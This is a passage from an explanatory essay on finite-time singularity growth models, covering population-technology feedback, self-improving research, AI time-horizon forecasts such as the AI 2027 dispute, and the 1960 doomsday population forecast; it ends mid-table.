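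With a fixed population, *A*′ = *BLA* gives exponential growth in technology. Without growth in technology, the Malthusian half of the model gives a constant population. The model reaches infinity at a finite date only when the two halves are combined, so that a larger population speeds up technological growth and better technology supports a larger population. Kremer found support for his prediction that the population growth rate was proportional to population over most of history, although the pattern broke down in the later twentieth century.

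The blow-up can occur without the generous assumption that every advance makes the next one proportionally easier. If technology instead follows *A*′ = *BLA*^*θ*, with *θ* below 1, existing technology helps less than proportionally. When *α* is one half, population rises in proportion to technology, so the growth rate of population is proportional to *L*^*θ*. This lowers *ε* from 1 to *θ*, and the blow-up comes later but still happens as long as *θ* is above zero.

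Sandberg describes an extension in which capital, such as machines and buildings, also contributes to research, with an exponent *β*, and savings from output pay for more of it. Technology can then reach infinity at a finite date even with a fixed population, if *θ* + *β* is greater than 1. If both are 0.6, for example, neither past inventions nor capital would produce explosive growth alone, but together they would, because capital grows along with technology and feeds back into it.

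Costs can also grow with the measure, so a strong feedback may never start. In a model of cities by Luís Bettencourt and colleagues, also in Sandberg's survey, income rises more than proportionally with a city's size, while maintenance costs rise proportionally. A city above a certain size grows towards a finite-time singularity. A city below that size has the same income formula but shrinks because maintenance exceeds income. Bettencourt and colleagues did not expect any city to reach the singularity. They expected a growing city to run short of resources and eventually collapse unless an innovation reset the conditions for growth. In their model, these resets must come at ever shorter intervals.

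### Researchers who speed up their own tools

Several writers have applied the same reasoning to computers that do research, because machines don't take decades to grow up as people do. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, built the earliest of these models in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) to estimate what would happen after machines reached human ability in fields such as computer science.

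His model has two quantities. The effective size of the computer science community is *c*, which counts machines as well as people and starts at 1. The computing power that a dollar buys is *x*, which also starts at 1. They follow two equations:

- *c*′ = *Rx*. The community grows at the rate of spending on machines, *R*, times the computing power that each dollar buys.
- (log *x*)′ = *Ac*. The growth rate of computing power per dollar is proportional to the size of the community.

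Solomonoff chose *A* so that a community of constant size 1 would double computing power per dollar every four years, roughly the trend he saw at the time. That makes *A* equal to log 2 divided by 4, or 0.1733. Combining the equations gives

*c*′ = *A*(*c*² − 1)/2 + *R*

For large *c*, the slope is close to a constant times *c*², so by Osgood's test *c* reaches infinity at a finite date. When *R* is 1, a year's spending at the initial price would buy machines equal to the whole human community.

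| Spending rate *R* | Blow-up date printed by Solomonoff | Date from integrating his equation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.62 years | 4.52 years |
| 0.1 | 11.11 years | 11.00 years |
| 0.01 | 21.51 years | 21.38 years |

Sandberg repeats the printed dates, which are five to seven weeks later than the equation implies. This difference does not affect the argument. In the table, cutting spending to a hundredth delays the blow-up by only 17 years, because computing power per dollar keeps growing in the meantime.

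Solomonoff thought *R* = 0.1 a reasonable case. He thought it very likely that the community of computer scientists would grow at least a hundredfold in the eleven years, but he did not expect it to become infinite. He wrote that such infinities usually indicate that the equations are breaking down. According to his equation, the community doubles after 5.3 years, reaches ten times its original size after 9.8 years and a hundred times after 10.9. The hundredfold increase therefore comes at nearly the same date as infinity, but forecasting it requires the equations to hold over a far smaller range.

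Solomonoff saw that the second equation is the weak point. Computing had become cheaper only because people kept inventing radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits. For technologies not yet discovered, he wrote, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past".

Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, reached a similar result in a different way. He assumed that each addition to the world's knowledge multiplies computer speed by a fixed factor. If a constant number of people add knowledge at a steady pace, speed grows exponentially. If computers add it at a rate proportional to their speed, speed grows at a rate proportional to its own square and becomes infinite at a finite date. Moravec then decided that his assumption was too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. He tried weaker links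 between knowledge and speed and found that even speed proportional to the square of knowledge produced a singularity. Growth slowed to an exponential only when he made speed directly proportional to knowledge.

The same feedback can be put without calculus. Suppose that computer speed doubles every two years when people do the research. Once machines do it, a doubling of their speed halves the time that they need for the next one. The doublings then take two years, one year, six months, three months and so on, and

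2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

Yudkowsky's 1996 essay *Staring into the Singularity* used a series in which infinitely many doublings take place within four years. *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, a 2010 paper by the philosopher David Chalmers, calls this a speed explosion and distinguishes it from an intelligence explosion, since a faster mind need not be more intelligent.

At the end of each step, the speed lies exactly on the hyperbola 1/(1 − *t*/4). After ten doublings, it is 1,024 times the original, and about 34 hours remain before the blow-up. The machines get no benefit from a doubling until it is complete. If they could use each small improvement immediately, starting at a growth rate that would double speed in two years if it stayed constant, the blow-up would come after 2.9 years.

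Growth can reach infinity at a finite date even if each doubling time is more than half the one before. If the first doubling took 2 years and each later one took 90 per cent as long as the one before, all the doublings would be complete within 20 years. Doubling times of 2 years, then 2/2, 2/3, 2/4 and so on shrink too slowly for this, like those of the double exponential, because their sum has no limit. Growth would still be very fast, with more than 12,000 doublings in the first 20 years.

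A more serious difficulty is that research happens in rounds. Somebody has to design a new chip or train a new AI system before it can help with the next one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the length of a round the generation time, and shows that a blow-up is impossible if that time has a minimum above zero. Suppose a measure starts at 1 and in each round gains the square of its level. It goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than three million. The corresponding continuous law, *P*′ = *P*², reaches infinity after one unit of time. But if each round takes a year, the measure is finite at every date, because only finitely many rounds fit into any finite period and each adds a finite amount.

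Growth that happens in rounds blows up only if the durations of the rounds have a finite sum and the gains have an infinite one. Beyond that, the size of the gains matters little. If the *n*th round takes 1/*n* of a year, there is no blow-up, however large the gains. If it takes 1/*n*^1.01 of a year, there is a blow-up after about a century, even when the gain in the *n*th round is only 1/*n*.

This objection rules out the literal version of the shrinking series, since nobody has suggested how to design and build a computer in zero time. It also weakens the continuous models of Solomonoff and Moravec, which tacitly assume that every improvement feeds back instantly. It leaves open how far the doubling times could fall, and a series that stops after ten doublings still produces a thousandfold increase.

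### Two kinds of growth explosion

Economists have a pair of terms for the two sides of Moravec's border. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, examine the claim that self-improving AI could lead to unbounded intelligence or economic growth. Following their terminology, Trammell and Korinek, in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, distinguish two cases:

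- In a Type I growth explosion, the growth rate rises without bound as time goes on.
- In a Type II growth explosion, growth accelerates so fast that output becomes infinite in a finite time.

Double exponential growth is Type I. Its growth rate rises without limit, but the growing quantity stays finite at every date, so this law gives no date for a singularity. Hyperbolic growth is Type II, which means the quantity reaches infinity at a finite date.

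Type I never appears in the family of power laws. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes a simple model from the chapter by Aghion and colleagues in which one parameter sets the returns to accumulated capability. Growth fades if returns are decreasing, and capability becomes infinite in finite time if they are increasing. The boundary between these cases is exponential growth.

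Type I becomes possible when something outside the loop drives the acceleration, as in Kurzweil's model. As Sandberg presents it, the growth rate of world knowledge is proportional to the available computing resources, which grow exponentially regardless of how much is known. The growth rate therefore rises exponentially, and knowledge follows a double exponential. Sandberg objects that it is unclear why the growth of knowledge would not affect the resources, since a more knowledgeable world could presumably afford more computers. He argues that any positive feedback of that kind would produce essentially the same behaviour as a power law, with a finite-time singularity.

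Osgood's test shows that this is slightly too strong. If resources rise in proportion to any power of knowledge, however small, then knowledge does blow up. If they rise only with its logarithm, the law is Moravec's *X*(1 + log *X*), and the growth remains of Type I. Kurzweil defended a law of this form in a discussion with Vinge and Moravec that Sandberg quotes. He said that when the number of people on the internet doubles, it serves twice as many people, but the value to each rises only with the logarithm of the number of users. The total value is then proportional to *n* log *n*. This argument concerns the value of a network, and Kurzweil did not explain why the growth of knowledge in general should follow the same formula. Another reason he stopped at a double exponential was that he found infinite information too unlikely.

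### Whether an infinite answer refutes a model

Some growth theorists have made that second reason into a rule. Sandberg quotes the economists Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen, who hold that a plausible account of the growth of knowledge must meet two conditions. First, knowledge must not become infinite in finite time, a condition they take from the economist Robert Solow. Second, it must shrink towards zero in the infinite past without ever having been zero at a finite date. They apply both conditions to the law *X*′ = *gX*^*φ*. Knowledge becomes infinite at a finite future date if *φ* is above 1, and started from zero at a finite past date if *φ* is below 1. They conclude that *φ* must equal 1, which means that knowledge must grow exponentially.

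Sandberg rejects the rule because it assumes that a model must hold for all time, while he accepts models that fit only for a while. He compares them to theories of gravity, whose singularities mark the limits of the theory without discrediting it elsewhere. He thinks a model's plausibility depends more on how well it fits the past and present than on how it might break down in the future.

The backward condition shows how much the rule excludes. With *φ* = ½ and a growth rate today of 3 per cent a year, the formula implies that knowledge was zero 67 years ago. That is absurd, but it doesn't mean the formula must be useless for the next decade. Likewise, a law with *φ* = 1.001 and the same growth rate reaches infinity in about 33,000 years, but for any practical purpose it is indistinguishable from the exponential that Hakenes and Irmen accept.

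In their defence, they were writing about the long-run evolution of knowledge, and a formula that somebody offers as a description of the whole of history does fail if it reaches infinity halfway through. But even then, exponential growth does not follow. The argument eliminates the other power laws, and plenty of laws are not power laws. An S-shaped logistic curve meets both conditions. So does a hyperbola with a brake, such as

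*P*′ = 0.03*P*²(1 − *P*/*K*)

where *K* is a ceiling that the measure approaches and never crosses. Rewriting the law in this way removes the infinity, and it may change almost nothing else. If *P* starts at 1 and *K* is a million, the measure reaches 1,000 about two hours later than it would without the brake, after more than 33 years of growth. It reaches half a million about three and a half hours after the date on which the simpler formula becomes infinite. To reject the simpler formula for its infinity would be to throw away an excellent forecast.

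This supports Sandberg, but not everything that people have inferred from blow-up dates. He quotes the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who fitted curves of this type to population and financial data. They held that a singularity, though never present in nature, signals "a fundamental and abrupt change of regime". That would be a fair description with a ceiling of a million, because the growth rate climbs to 750,000 per cent a year and then collapses within hours. With a ceiling of 10, the formula without the brake still becomes infinite in year 33. But the measure with the brake reaches 5 in year 34, about seven years later than it would without the brake, and its growth rate peaks there at 7.5 per cent a year. The blow-up date then passes during a long boom, without any abrupt change.

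## How steepness depends on the axes, the measure and the clock

A growth law such as *P*′ = *aP*^(1+*ε*) does not specify what *P* measures or whose clock measures the time *t*. Changing either can turn steady growth into growth that reaches infinity in finite time, or the reverse, even though the events described are the same. Anyone who draws the curve must also choose a scale for the axes, but that choice affects only how the curve looks.

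### The axes

Most charts run from zero to the highest value in the data, and stretch or squeeze the years to fit the page. On a square chart of this kind, an exponential with growth rate *g* drawn over *W* years ends with a slope on paper of *g* times *W*. The angle at the right-hand edge therefore depends on how many years the chart covers. For the exponential that starts at 100 and grows by 1 per cent a year:

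| Chart runs from year 0 to year | Angle at the right-hand edge | Sharpest bend |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 45° | year 65 |
| 500 | 79° | year 304 |
| 1,000 | 84° | year 735 |
| 5,000 | 89° | year 4,574 |

An exponential curve has no moment when slow progress gives way to fast progress, though people often take its sharpest bend, the "knee", for one. On paper, that bend always falls where the curve rises at about 35 degrees, and its date depends on the scale. Year 304 is the knee of the 500-year chart, but on the 1,000-year chart the curve rises at about half a degree in that year.

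The reason is that 10·e^(*t*/100) equals e^((*t*+230)/100). Magnifying this exponential tenfold has the same effect as moving it 230 years to the left, so every part of the curve is a scaled copy of every other part. A short stretch of the curve looks straight. Ten years of 1 per cent growth add 10.5 per cent, while a straight line with the same starting slope would add 10. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) contrasts an "intuitive linear view" of history with a "historical exponential view". Someone who saw only a short stretch of an exponential could reasonably hold the linear view.

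The bend of a hyperbola also moves with the scale. As the vertical axis is extended, the bend moves closer to the date at which the curve becomes infinite, but never past it. On a square chart of the hyperbola that becomes infinite in year 100, the sharpest bend falls in year 68 if the vertical axis stops at 1,000, in year 97 if it stops at 100,000, and in the last four months before year 100 if it stops at ten million. The bend of an exponential moves later without limit as the chart covers more years.

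A logarithmic axis separates the two kinds of curve more clearly. It gives equal space to equal multiples, so the distance from 100 to 1,000 is the same as from 1,000 to 10,000, and the slope shows the growth rate. An exponential becomes a straight line, and a double exponential becomes an ordinary exponential with a movable knee. The hyperbola still becomes vertical in year 100, because its growth rate rises without limit as that year approaches. But the angle of a straight line is meaningless without the numbers on the axes. If a square chart runs from the first value to the last, an exponential is the diagonal, whether it grows by 1 per cent a year or by 50.

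### A curve that always looks vertical ahead

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* that exponential progress always looks "vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", although it is one smooth curve. An exponential does look this way from every point on it. At 1 per cent a year, the level 500 years ahead is 148 times the present level, and the level 500 years ago was 1/148 of it, whether the present is year 200 or year 900.

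The view ahead therefore cannot show that the present is special. Altman nevertheless thinks it is. He opens his essay by saying that people are past the event horizon and that the takeoff has started. In July 2026, he said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*).

His essay gives better reasons for this than the shape of the curve. It argues that AI already speeds up research, including AI research, and that progress would be very different if a decade's research took a year or a month. But research would then be 10 or 120 times as fast, and a curve whose growth rate rises that much is no longer the same exponential. The date of the rise would be visible on any scale. Altman could be right that such a change has begun, but the smooth exponential doesn't support that claim, and the change would then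 be what makes the present special.

Quiroz-Gutierrez also quotes Brian Jackson, a research director at the Info-Tech Research Group, who did not think the singularity had arrived. His reason was that AI was not yet setting its own goals or able to sustain itself. Neither Jackson's objection nor Altman's argument about research depends on how steep a graph looks.

### Relabelling the measure

Suppose somebody reports *h*(*P*) instead of *P*, where *h* is a strictly increasing function. The ranking of levels stays the same, but the shape of the curve can change greatly.

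If *h* has no upper limit, applying it to *P* doesn't remove a blow-up. When *P* goes to infinity at some date, its logarithm, the logarithm of its logarithm and its hundredth root also go to infinity at that date, though they rise much more slowly on the way.

If *h* has an upper limit, the blow-up disappears. The function *P*/(1+*P*) turns 1 into 0.5, 9 into 0.9 and 999 into 0.999, and stays below 1 however large *P* becomes. Applying it to the hyperbola *P* = 1/(1 − *t*/100) gives 1/(2 − *t*/100). This curve starts at 0.5 and reaches 1 in year 100, when it is rising by only 0.01 a year, even though *P*, which describes the same process, becomes infinite at that date.

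The reverse is also possible. An exponential stays finite under any relabelling that gives a finite number for every finite level, but a measure with a ceiling can become infinite if the new scale is infinite at the ceiling. Take a machine whose failure rate falls steadily from 10 per cent to zero over ten years:

| Year | Failure rate | Tasks per failure | Number of tasks with an even chance of no failure | Chance of 100 tasks without a failure |
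|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10 | 6.6 | 0.003% |
| 5 | 5% | 20 | 13.5 | 0.6% |
| 9 | 1% | 100 | 69 | 37% |
| 9.9 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 693 | 90% |
| 10 | 0 | infinite | infinite | 100% |

All these columns describe the same machine. Its failure rate falls in a straight line, and its number of tasks per failure follows a hyperbola that becomes infinite in year 10. Its chance of 100 successes in a row stays near zero for years and then rises sharply, although never faster than 100 percentage points a year.

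The straight line is no more believable at the end than the hyperbola, because a failure rate cannot fall below zero and the steady decline must stop by year 10. If the rate levelled off at 0.01 per cent, tasks per failure would level off at 10,000. If the rate halved every year, it would never reach zero, and tasks per failure would grow exponentially.

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter gives a similar example from chess. He defines a singularity as an infinite change in an observable quantity in finite time. Suppose that perfect play scores 1 and that the best program at time *t* scores *t*, so its score rises steadily to 1 at time 1. If intelligence is instead measured as 1/(1 − *t*), it becomes infinite at that time. Hutter calls this a mathematical singularity but doubts that a real intelligence explosion would accompany it. He finds the original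 scale more plausible, because a program that scores 0.001 more than another is only slightly better, wherever the two fall on the scale.

He then gives a reason to take the stretched scale more seriously. Among rivals who are all close to perfect, a tiny advantage might decide which of them survives or gains power. So knowing the ceiling on ability is not enough to determine how much the last small improvement matters, and a scale that measures the quality of play well may be a poor guide to who wins.

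It is fair to call relabelling a trick when a quantity has a natural scale. Nobody would report the world's population as *P*/(1+*P*), because counting people gives a scale on which two million is twice one million and means twice as many mouths to feed. Computing speed and output in constant prices also have natural scales, at least roughly. But a test score usually has none, so it may show that one system is better than another without showing that the gap between scores of 60 and 70 equals the gap between 70 and 80. When people can only rank an ability, every increasing relabelling fits the facts equally well, and the steepness of the curve depends on how someone chose to design the scale.

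Even among measures with natural scales, somebody has to choose one. Alexander Chislenko, another contributor to the 1998 discussion of Vinge's paper, complained that people choose badly. They first plotted population, which for a time followed a hyperbolic "law". When population growth slowed, they turned to energy consumption, then to expansion into space, and then to computer memory and speed. He thought that people naturally pay most attention to quantities that are "just about to peak", since these are the hottest current trends. All of history then looks like a preparation for the explosion of that one quantity. (He had once worked out with his son when the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if he kept doubling his height every five years.)

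Chislenko's suspicion makes sense for S-shaped growth, which is steepest halfway to its ceiling. Measures chosen because they have recently been steep will tend to be ones that are about to slow down. The last item on his list is an exception, since computers have become far faster since 1998. His suspicion is still a good reason to choose the measure before looking at the curves.

### The time horizon of AI systems

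The choice of scale has affected forecasts of AI. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, expresses their ability as a time horizon. It gives models tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. A model's 50 per cent horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. Its 80 per cent horizon, defined in the same way, is shorter. METR (2026) reports that in its original data the horizon of the leading models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

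*Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, breaks a long task into a sequence of steps. A horizon then behaves much like the number of steps that can be completed with an even chance of no failure. In the simplest version, every step has the same small chance of ruining the task. A 1 per cent chance gives a 50 per cent horizon of 69 steps, and a 0.1 per cent chance gives 693. If the horizon doubles every seven months, the failure rate per step halves every seven months, and an infinite horizon would need a failure rate of zero.

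*AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025, relied partly on a curve that does reach infinity. The group estimated when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do all the coding of a leading AI company's best engineer, faster and more cheaply. One method was to extend METR's trend until the 80 per cent horizon was long enough. In some runs of the model each doubling took the same time, and in others each took 10 per cent less time than the one before.

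If the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite at month 40. The pseudonymous physicist titotal derived the general formula in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* in June 2025. The horizon becomes infinite at time *T*₀/*α*, where *T*₀ is the length of the first doubling and *α* is the fraction by which each doubling is shorter than the last. With *α* at 0.1, the horizon at time *t* is its starting value times (1 − *t*/(10*T*₀))^(−6.58), which is the simple growth law from earlier with *ε* at about 0.15.

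The forecasters' central estimates were a starting horizon of 15 minutes and a first doubling of 4.5 months. Before the model's other adjustments, and with 2,000 hours in a working year, these numbers give:

| Horizon | Month reached if each doubling is 10% shorter | Month reached if every doubling takes 4.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 0 | 0 |
| 8 hours | 18 | 22.5 |
| 256 hours | 29 | 45 |
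| 131 working years | 39.5 | 90 |
| 134,000 working years | 43 | 135 |
| infinite | 45 | never |

As titotal found, the formula gives complex numbers for later dates, but a horizon must be a real number. The starting horizon does not appear in *T*₀/*α*, so a model that began with a horizon of a nanosecond would reach an infinite horizon in the same month. When a Reddit user lowered the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the simulation still gave a median date of 2035 for the superhuman coder.

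On the accelerating curve, the required horizon hardly matters either. According to titotal, one of the two main forecasters thought a superhuman coder needed a horizon of about a month and a half, and the other thought ten years. The curve reaches those two horizons less than eight months apart, but the gap would be more than two years if every doubling took the same time. The percentage by which each doubling gets easier matters far more. The caption of a graph in *AI 2027* gave this figure as 15 per cent, although the model used 10. At 15 per cent, the horizon becomes infinite in month 30 instead of month 45.

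As titotal acknowledged, the model switched to another method once the horizon reached the required length, so it never forecast an infinite horizon. But titotal saw no strong evidence for this curve, and fitted two curves to METR's 11 data points to show how little the data constrained the choice. Both grew faster than exponentially and fitted about equally well, but one gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months.

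In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* accepted that many curves fit the data, that the original case for the accelerating one was underdeveloped, and that there had been some errors. With one forecaster's settings, correcting the problems that titotal and another critic had found moved the median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. But the group stood by the accelerating curve and said it should have given that curve more weight than the original 45 per cent.

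Its main argument depends on the AI Futures Project defining the horizon relative to people, as the time that a successful person needs for a task. An AI that could do every human task at a high enough success rate would then have an infinite horizon, because no human task would be too long for it. If the horizon instead measured a task's intrinsic difficulty, such as its number of steps, an infinite horizon would mean unlimited ability. An exponential never reaches infinity, so the horizon must at some stage grow faster than exponentially if AI is to do every human task with a finite amount of computing power and better algorithms.

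This is a good argument that the scale ends at human ability. If a chess program were rated by the strongest person it beats half the time, a program that beat the world champion every time would be off the scale, although it might have improved only a little since the week before. Similarly, an infinite horizon on the human-relative definition would be important, because AI would be at least as good as people at tasks of every length, but the progress that led to it could have been steady.

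Even then, the horizon becomes infinite only under some definitions of success. The original *AI 2027* write-up, which titotal quotes, noted that METR grades models on their own success rate, not on whether they beat people. People also fail more often on longer tasks, so an AI could beat them at every length while its own success rate fell towards zero. Its horizon would be finite if it had to succeed 80 per cent of the time, but could be infinite if it only had to do better than people.

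The AI Futures Project has a second argument, which doesn't depend on the infinity. Going from tasks that take 1,000 years to tasks that take 2,000 should require fewer new skills than going from one minute to two, so later doublings should be easier. Titotal doubted this for AI systems, which learn from examples, because there are far more examples and tutorials for short tasks than for long ones. Better data could eventually settle this disagreement about how AI learns, but METR's data are not sufficient. METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest. It also found that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks are in the set.

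The AI Futures Project's revised model, *AI Futures Model* (December 2025), keeps the view that the horizon "should eventually shoot to infinity", but lets users choose exponential or slower growth instead. It forecasts the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the earlier model did. Most of the delay comes from a different treatment of how much AI speeds up AI research, so it isn't evidence about the shape of the horizon curve.

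The same group doesn't expect every measure of AI ability to accelerate like this. Its best guess is that the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines more than 40 tests, will rise in a straight line against the logarithm of computing power, adjusted for better algorithms. It calls this the counterpart of exponential growth in the horizon. So the same AI systems could climb steadily on the index while their horizon becomes infinite. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote of the index in his newsletter *Import AI 458* (2026) that other people see a bunch of lines going up, but that he feels vertigo because he knows something about what underlies them. If his vertigo is justified, it is because of what the systems can do at each score, which the slope of the index does not show.

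### The clock

All the growth laws so far have used calendar time. Hutter asked what would happen if the people watching an explosion and the minds taking part in it lived at different speeds. He imagined a society of minds running as software in a simulated world. If faster computers speed up the whole simulation, the inhabitants' thoughts and surroundings speed up equally. They could notice the change only by observing the outside world, which would appear to slow down.

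The earlier series of ever shorter doublings, in which computers do the research that speeds them up, shows the effect.

| Doublings completed | Years on the inside clock | Calendar time left before infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 years |
| 1 | 2 | 2 years |
| 5 | 10 | 6 weeks |
| 10 | 20 | 34 hours |
| 20 | 40 | 2 minutes |

People outside would see computing speed head for infinity within four years, while for the inhabitants it would double every two years for ever. Their history is an ordinary exponential with no special date. Hutter points out that a hyperbolic speed-up of this kind would fit an endless subjective future into a finite stretch of real time. The inhabitants would see the outside universe slow down and finally halt, but only after living through infinitely many years. He compares this to a black hole in reverse. An astronaut who falls into a black hole reaches its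 centre in a finite time by his own clock, while a distant observer sees him slow down and never quite vanish.

The people outside might not see an explosion of intelligence either. If the society kept to a fixed amount of matter and only made its computers more efficient, observers could at first record events and replay them in slow motion, but they would fall further and further behind, and eventually their recording equipment would be too slow. Well-compressed information also looks like random noise, so Hutter suspected that a very advanced society might become hard to distinguish from noise. If the society instead kept turning more matter into computers, people outside would soon be competing with it for resources and would probably lose. They would certainly notice that, but they would see expansion and speed rather than intelligence. Hutter concluded that an intelligence explosion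 might be unobservable, and asked whether one has really happened if nobody inside or outside the society experiences it.

His clearest case depends on everything speeding up together, which might not happen in a real society. If the minds sped up but their laboratories did not, they would experience a longer wait between observations, with more time to think about each one. At a thousand times human speed, a one-week experiment would seem to last 19 years. The inhabitants would then notice a change, but it might feel to them more like a shortage of data than an explosion.

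Calendar time is still the sensible choice for most purposes, because people live by it and a forecast for people should use it. The clock also has to be independent of the measure, or the choice of clock will determine the shape of the curve. For example, any growing quantity appears to grow exponentially if time is measured by its own doublings. The inside clock in the table comes close to this, because computer speed determines both the amount of progress and how fast the clock runs.

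Altman also writes that "from a relativistic perspective" the singularity happens bit by bit, and that living through it will probably feel impressive but manageable. Hutter's argument does not support this, because the people in Altman's essay do not think any faster than before. Altman's reason is instead that people are amazed by a new ability, then get used to it and want the next one. He may be right, but people need a certain amount of calendar time to get used to things. If the curve were steep enough, new abilities would arrive faster than people could adjust, even if the curve were smooth.

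### What a definition has to fix

Definitions of "vertical" differ in which choices affect whether a process qualifies. The table shows which changes to those choices can alter the answer while the events stay the same.

| Change | Angle on the chart | Slope above a stated number | Growth rate above a stated number | Level infinite by some date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stretching an axis or making it logarithmic | yes | no | no | no |
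| Counting in thousands instead of units | only if the axis stays the same | yes, unless the number changes too | no | no |
| Squaring the measure | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Replacing *P* with *P*/(1+*P*) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Using the clock of a society that speeds up hyperbolically | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The angle on the chart is therefore useless as a definition. A threshold for the growth rate is much better because it does not depend on the measure's units, but squaring a measure doubles its growth rate, so the definition has to name the exact measure. Blow-up is the least sensitive to these choices. A measure that blows up still does so after squaring, taking logarithms or any other relabelling without an upper limit, so the definition has to specify a clock but can use any of these versions of the measure. However, it requires the measure to actually become infinite.

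"Progress will become vertical" is therefore neither true nor false until somebody specifies a measure, a scale for it, a clock and a condition for the curve to meet. "World output, in constant prices, will double within a single calendar year before 2100" includes all four, so it will turn out to be true or false. People can only rank some abilities, and claims about the slope or growth rate of those abilities are neither true nor false until somebody supplies a scale. But "An AI will do better than every person at every task" depends only on the ranking, so it could come true however steep the curve is.

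## Population, output and the limits on real growth

World population avoids most of the difficulties with scales and clocks, and historians' estimates of it go back thousands of years. It followed a hyperbola for long enough that in 1960 three researchers calculated the day it would become infinite, 13 November 2026. We can now compare this predicted finite-time singularity with what happened.

### The forecast for 13 November 2026

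In *Doomsday*, published in *Science*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) questioned the usual way of modelling populations. Biologists generally assumed that crowding slows growth because animals compete for food and become easier prey. The resulting S-curve had fitted fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes reasonably well. The three, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, thought that people might differ from fruit flies because they communicate. People can form coalitions until the whole population is in effect one player in a game against nature. A larger population could then live better and grow faster.

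They assumed that the growth rate is proportional to *N*^(1/*k*), where *N* is the number of people and *k* is a constant to estimate from data. This is the simple growth law *P*′ = *aP*^(1+*ε*) with *ε* equal to 1/*k*, so it reaches infinity at a finite date for any positive *k*. They then searched the literature for estimates of world population since the time of Christ, dropped those that seemed to be copies of one another, and kept 24. The best fit was

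*N* = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

where *t* is the calendar year. The formula typically missed the estimates by about 7 per cent. Since *k* came out at 0.99, *ε* is about 1.01, which is almost exactly the hyperbola of the earlier tables.

The .87 in the date corresponds to 13 November. The margin of error was five and a half years either way, so the data were not precise enough to identify a day. Yakovenko (2025) explains in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* that the day was a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The forecast was only that population would approach infinity if it went on growing as it had for two thousand years.

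The table compares the formula with rounded official estimates, in billions of people.

| Date | Formula | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.59 | 4.1 |
| 1985 | 4.44 | 4.9 |
| 2000 | 6.88 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| 13 November 2026 | infinite | 8.3 |

The last figure comes from Statistics Times' *World population* (2026), which uses projections the United Nations published in 2024. It puts the population at 8,300,678,395 on 1 July 2026, growing by 0.83 per cent a year. At that rate, the population would be about 8.33 billion on the date when it was predicted to become infinite.

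For three decades the forecast looked accurate or, if anything, too low. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists follow-ups including "Is Doomsday on Target?" (1975) and "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987). The historian Alan MacEachern, cited in UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity’s collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026), says the formula did better than most demographers' forecasts in the 1970s and 1980s. Population began to fall behind the forecast in about 1993.

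The growth rate would have shown that the formula was failing about three decades before the population level did. The formula sets this rate at 0.99 divided by the number of years left, so it should have risen from 1.5 per cent in 1960 to 2.4 per cent in 1985, 3.7 per cent in 2000 and 14 per cent in 2020. But the biologist Joel Cohen, whom UA.News also cites, dates the peak of the actual growth rate to the early 1960s, within a few years of the paper's publication. Population was already above the curve and for a while grew faster than the formula required, so the curve took thirty years to catch up. The growth rate is therefore the first thing to check for signs that a hyperbolic trend is ending.

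UA.News calls the 1960 model exponential, which is a common mistake. The model's most interesting feature is that it gives a date at which population becomes infinite, and an exponential fitted to the same estimates would not have given one.

Von Foerster and his colleagues wrote that humanity's great-great-grandchildren would not starve, because technology had always kept up with population, but that "They will be squeezed to death." They thought people could prevent this with a "peoplo-stat", a control on births that would hold population at whatever level people chose. In 1960 that meant cutting the birth rate by about half, or the average family to just over two children. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) reports that the global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was then.

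The demographer Frank Swiaczny says in Rhein-Zeitung's *Weltbevölkerungstag* that the world population is still growing because large generations have reached childbearing age and people are living longer. But women now have about 2.2 children on average, down from four in the mid-1970s.

### When the hyperbola began and ended

The 1960 paper treated two thousand years of population growth as a single pattern. It claimed that Charlemagne could have used its formula to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. If it was right, hyperbolic growth was a very old feature of human history, which makes its end in the twentieth century more surprising.

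Victor Yakovenko, a physicist at the University of Maryland, tested this with estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2023. His method is simple enough to use with a ruler. If *N* = *C*/(*T* − *t*), then 1/*N* = (*T* − *t*)/*C*, which falls by the same amount every year and reaches zero at the date *T*. On a graph of 1/*N*, a hyperbola is therefore a straight line, and population becomes infinite where the line meets the axis. Yakovenko found four periods:

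| Period | Pattern | Population becomes infinite if the pattern continues |
|---|---|---|
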